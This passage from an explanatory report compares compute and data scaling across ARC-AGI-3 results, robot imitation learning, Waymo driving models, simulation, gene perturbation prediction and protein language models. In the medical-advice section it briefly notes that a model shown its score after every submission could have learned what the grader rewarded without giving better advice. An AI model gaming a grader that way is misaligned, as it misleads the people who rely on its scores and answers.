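| Very high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |

With the Standard harness, maximum effort gave the highest score at the lowest cost. More reasoning before each move apparently saved compute overall, perhaps because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it. "Reasoning effort" is therefore a poor measure of the compute a whole task takes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Better memory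 therefore improved the score more than longer reasoning did, and at a lower cost.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5 percent earlier in 2026, for more than $10,000. Astra's best Standard run cost at most 2.6 times as much and scored about 42 times as high. People were still much cheaper, at about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as a model gets more time to think.

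### Problems with clear answers

In December 2024, Narayanan, Kapoor and Stroebl argued that inference compute is useful mainly for problems with clear correct answers, such as mathematics and programming. They found it hard to see how it could make a big difference in writing or translation (quoted in Willison, 2024). A model that has never learned the idioms of a rare language can't work them out by reasoning.

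They have been right about mathematics and programming. The proofs of open problems in 2026 went well beyond what most people expected of the method, but they are consistent with the argument. Factual questions are harder for the argument to explain. A question about someone's birthday has a clear correct answer that is easy to check against a record, yet longer reasoning barely helped Zhao and colleagues' models recall such facts. These results fit the translation example better than the general rule, because in both cases the model lacks information that it can't derive.

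Medical advice is a possible exception in the other direction. The questions in the medical test that McFadyen and colleagues used have no single right answer, and a language model grades the responses against criteria that doctors wrote. Repeated submissions raised scores on this test too. But in one version of the experiment the model saw its score after every submission, so it could have learned what the grader rewarded without giving better advice. None of their seven tests covers creative writing or translation, the two tasks that should benefit least according to the 2024 argument.

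## Robots and cell biology, where data are scarce

Neither longer training nor longer reasoning can give a model facts that its data don't contain. Robots and living cells have no exact simulator like the rules of Go, so a new training example usually takes a person's time, a machine or a laboratory experiment.

### More compute with the same data

Suppose a robot's error follows the formula E = F + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), where N is model size, D is the amount of data, and both exponents are 0.5. The floor F is 2 points, limited model size adds 10 points, and limited data adds 20.

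| Model size | Amount of data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 32 |
| 100 times | Original | 23 |
| 10,000 times | Original | 22.1 |
| 100 times | Doubled | 17.1 |
| 100 times | 10 times | 9.3 |

With the original data, the error cannot fall below 22 points. Once the model is 100 times larger, doubling the data helps far more than enlarging the model any further.

Training longer on a small dataset can make a model worse. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) trained models to predict people's hand movements, using 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. The models with the most video improved throughout training, but those with the least soon began to overfit, and their predictions on new video got worse.

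### New places or more demonstrations

The amount of information in a dataset depends on its variety as well as its size. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) compared the effects of variety and size for robots that learn by copying people. The demonstrators used a hand-held gripper that records its own movements, so they could work in ordinary rooms without a robot.

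One task was to pour water from a bottle into a mug, and another was to place a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the team recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in every place. They trained separate policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 places, using different fractions of the demonstrations, then tested them in eight new places with new objects. In other experiments they varied only the places or only the objects. The study used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 test runs.

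The gap between the robots' scores and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects. More demonstrations in the same places helped only at first. With 8, 16 and 32 places, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. Four people then spent one afternoon collecting data for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, and the robots succeeded about 90 percent of the time in new places.

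Lin and colleagues predicted that raising the score on the mouse task from 0.93 to 0.99 would take 1,191 places instead of 32. They did not test this prediction, and with only six points on each curve, they did not try to estimate a floor.

They also varied the size of the network on the pouring task. Enlarging the part that processes images raised the score from 0.66 to 0.90. Enlarging the part that chooses movements did not help, and its largest version scored 0.83, below the middle one's 0.90. The image part was DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and had already been trained on a huge collection of pictures. Without that pretraining, the score was 0.03. Extra size therefore helped in the part of the network that could draw on plentiful data from elsewhere.

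### Learning from video of people

Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. The largest robot collection that Lin and colleagues describe had just over a million recorded movements. Collecting data by steering robots remotely is slow and expensive, so several developers now record people doing things with their own hands.

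Two companies report the largest collections, and both are making claims about their own products. Generalist published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* in November 2025 and *GEN-1* in April 2026. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced its DYNA-2 model in a press release that August. *EgoScale* is also a developer's study, led by NVIDIA. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), who work at several universities and NVIDIA, released the data, code and models for *Open-HumanWAM*, which makes their results easier to check.

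| Source | Hours of human activity | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist, GEN-0 | 270,000 | Prediction error falls as a power law in the amount of data |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | over 500,000 | 99% average success on selected tasks, up from 64% for GEN-0 |
| Dyna Robotics, DYNA-2 | over 1 million | Success in precise manufacturing tasks rises from 20% to 80–90% with more pretraining |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 | Loss falls by about the same amount with each doubling of the hours |
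| Ma and colleagues | 100 to 50,000 | Success in simulation rises by about the same amount with each doubling |

The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 can't be credited to data alone, because Generalist also changed the algorithms, added reinforcement learning and used more compute. Generalist admits that some tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent. Dyna Robotics says it left the task-specific data unchanged, which makes a better comparison, but its claim comes from a press release, which is weak evidence.

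Prediction error is also an uncertain guide to how well a robot will perform. Lin and colleagues found that error on demonstrations left out of training often did not match performance in real tests. Zheng and colleagues found a strong match between the two. The average completion score on their real robot also rose with every increase in the hours of video. They usually ran only ten trials per policy on each task, because a person has to set up every trial.

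GEN-0's smallest models, with a billion parameters, stopped improving during training, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist concluded that robotics was "no longer limited by data". That may have been true of its small models, but data still take time to collect. At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist reported in 2025, going from 500,000 hours to 5 million would take almost nine years, though the company expected to collect data faster. Its experiments also suggested that quality and variety mattered more than volume, which agrees with the results from the 32 places.

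Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in video of people. Success rose faster when they added new tasks and scenes along with more hours than when they added only hours. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, which quadrupled the total, raised real robots' average success from 20.0 to 30.5 percent on 20 tasks they had not been trained on.

It can be hard to tell whether a robot has learned to generalise or has seen something similar before. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a robot that loads a sweet potato into an air fryer when someone gives it step-by-step instructions. Its developer, Physical Intelligence, presented this as a new combination of known skills. But the training data included a different robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. The company concedes that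 with so much data, nobody can say for certain which tasks are new.

A newer Generalist model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its parameters. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, according to the Chinese technology article *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026). If that comparison is right, the pretraining data still determine which tasks a short demonstration can teach.

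The shortage of robot data therefore depends partly on what counts as robot data. Video of people has greatly increased the amount of usable data, though it doesn't record forces or show how a particular robot moves. In *EgoScale*, a small collection of matched recordings, with 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots, helped adapt the model to a robot.

### Waymo's driving data

Driving data are more plentiful because cars record them as they travel. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo used 447,000 hours of driving by its human safety drivers. Their models predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users from the previous 5 seconds.

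Loss fell with compute across 84 models with up to 118 million parameters. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on 2.8 times as many examples. The best model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model for the same compute, so more of the compute went into processing data.

The curve bent, and a power law with a floor fitted much better than one without. The floor may come from the data and inputs rather than from driving itself. The 541 million training examples were taken from about 60 million half-minute recordings. Each example covers 16 seconds and the next usually starts 1.5 seconds later, so neighbouring examples share about nine tenths of their content. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor is caused by this overlap, the limited size of the dataset and the simplified description of the road that the models received.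 If they are right, more varied recordings or richer inputs could lower it.

Waymo's cars also record the drivers around them. Models trained only on other road users could also predict the Waymo car's movements. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two or three miles of driving by Waymo's staff. The same cars collected all of this data, so recordings from other sources might be less useful.

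### Simulation and the gap to reality

Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy in simulation on about 1,000 computer-generated robot bodies with two, four or six legs. The policy then controlled real robots, including some with altered joints, without further training. Building and testing a thousand real robots would have been impractical.

A policy trained in simulation also learns the simulator's mistakes. If a simulated box is less slippery than the real one, the policy learns to grip too lightly, and more training in that simulator won't correct it. Developers can vary the friction, weight and lighting at random so that the policy doesn't depend on one value of each, but this covers only the differences they thought to include. Walking on hard ground is easier to simulate than folding a towel or pouring water. Generalist points out that friction and blurred images become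 bigger problems as robots move faster.

Even a change of scene within a simulator can lower a robot model's success rate. The version of *Open-HumanWAM* pretrained only on human video succeeded in 92 percent of simulated tasks in tidy scenes like those in its robot demonstrations, but in only 69 percent when the scenes varied at random. A later version, also pretrained on robot data and given pictures of the goal, reached 85 percent in the varied scenes.

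Waymo tested the model in simulation, where it chose an action every tenth of a second for 30 seconds. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as pretraining compute increased, again towards an apparent floor. But some of the simulated road users only replayed recorded movements, and others were models trained to imitate people. A replayed pedestrian doesn't step back when a car comes too close, so the results may not carry over fully to real streets.

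Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* proposes pretraining robots on demonstrations and then using reinforcement learning in simulators built from real scenes. This is still a research plan. If it works, compute will become more useful wherever developers can make the simulation accurate enough, and collecting data will still matter where they can't.

### Gene changes and very simple predictions

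A gene's expression is how active it is in a cell, and biologists can measure the expression of thousands of genes at once. They can also make a gene more or less active, which they call a perturbation, and see how the others respond. One common dataset covers 19,264 genes, which form about 186 million possible pairs. Nobody can test every pair, so a program that predicted the results would be useful.

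Several large networks pretrained on millions of cells seemed able to predict the effects of gene perturbations. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of them, including scGPT and scFoundation, and two other deep learning models, GEARS and CPA.

Their first dataset had results for 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a line of cancer cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs, with five different random splits. One baseline always predicted no change. Another added up the two separate effects:

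predicted expression = y_A + y_B − y_0

where y_A and y_B are the expression levels after changing each gene alone and y_0 is the level in untreated cells. Every model had a substantially larger error than this sum, which used no data on pairs. Nor could any model beat the "no change" baseline at finding the cases where two genes together have a surprising effect.

The team then tested predictions for single genes that the models had never seen perturbed, using three more datasets. One baseline was the average response to all the perturbations in the training data. Another was a linear model:

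Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b

Y is the table of expression levels, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. G contains ten numbers describing each measured gene, and P contains ten describing each perturbed gene. W contains the fitted links between them, and b is the average expression level of each measured gene. No deep learning model consistently beat either baseline. UCE, one of the pretrained models, did no better with 33 layers than with 4.

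A linear model consistently beat all the others when its P came from perturbation experiments on a different cell line. Gene descriptions from networks pretrained on ordinary cells helped only a little. Data from ordinary cells show which genes tend to be active together, but not what happens when somebody changes one.

The data also contain far fewer different perturbations than cells. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* used a screen with over 170,000 cells but only 1,543 perturbations, or about 110 cells for each. Measuring more cells under the same perturbations gives more precise estimates of their effects, much as more demonstrations in one kitchen help a robot in that kitchen, but it reveals nothing about untested genes.

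Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review the code for the comparison. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells or other laboratory cell lines, and limited the final training of each model to three days. Other teams found similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) describes a simple method that beat leading deep learning models. *Systema*, by Viñas Torné and colleagues, reports that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

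### The dispute over scoring

Miller and colleagues argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the poor results come largely from the metrics used to score the models rather than from the models themselves.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose each perturbation changes five genes specific to it by one unit each, along with many others that respond to every perturbation. The average response predicts the shared changes correctly but misses the five specific ones, for a total squared error of about 5. A model that predicts every change but is off by 0.1 on each of 1,000 genes has a total squared error of 10. The model scores worse, although only it predicts which five genes change. If the score counted only those five, the model's error would be 0.05 and the average's would still be about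 5.

Palla's *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* explains two remedies. Researchers can design a score to give more weight to the genes that a perturbation affects most. They can also check a score with a positive control, a "prediction" made from other cells that had the same perturbation. A good score should rank this control far above the average response.

Some measures instead make models look too good. Changing different genes can alter cells in similar ways compared with untreated ones, and slides from EMBL (2025), where Huber works, explain how this inflates a common correlation score.

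Flawed scoring does not explain all the failures. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried other measures and other selections of genes and got the same overall result. They also found that for most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary from one perturbation to another, so no measure could show that those predictions captured the effect of a particular perturbation. *Diversity by Design* (2025) treats this as a fault that better training can reduce, so the training objective may be part of the problem.

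The question was still open in 2026. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from that year, reports that the large models do better on some measures in newer tests, but concludes that "the jury is still out". *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, also from 2026, reports that a simple correction did at least as well as deep networks on four datasets. But it tested predictions of how new groups of cells respond to a known stimulus, so it did not repeat the 2025 test.

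Perturbation data from another cell line improved even a linear model, so the failure is unlikely to be permanent. More perturbation experiments seem much more promising than using more compute to train on data from ordinary cells.

### Protein models and natural sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict them much as an ordinary language model predicts words. Natural sequences are plentiful, but there are few measurements of how well altered proteins work. Researchers use ProteinGym, a collection of such measurements, to test whether proteins with mutations to which a model assigns higher probability also work better in the laboratory.

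Larger models might stop improving on this test while still improving on others. Pascal Notin, who led the work on ProteinGym, raised this possibility in a May 2025 post called "Have we hit the scaling wall for protein language models?" *One protein is all you need* (2024, later revised) cites the post.

For protein language models, the evidence depends on the measure. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that the loss on sequences follows a power law and that larger models in the ESM family perform better. It concludes that today's models need more training. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) found that training reached a plateau regardless of the size of the model or dataset. ESM-2, which was trained more heavily than the paper's own models, outperformed them mainly on sequences similar to the training data.

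*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) tested how data affect fitness predictions by comparing models trained on the sequences available in successive years from 2011 to 2024. It found no clear scaling law on ProteinGym. It concludes that the field has not yet reached the point where more data stop helping, but the results would fit equally well if more sequences of the same kind do little for this task.

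One possible reason is that a protein sequence can be common in a database without working better. Suppose two versions of a protein work equally well, but biologists have sequenced a hundred relatives of a species that has the first version and only three relatives of a species that has the second. A model that predicts the database accurately will assign a much higher probability to the first version. A larger model may reproduce this difference more exactly, which lowers its loss without improving its ranking of mutations.

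If that is the cause, compute could become useful again with a different objective or with training data that measure function. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* tested the second option by combining the models with laboratory measurements, and still found no clear scaling law.
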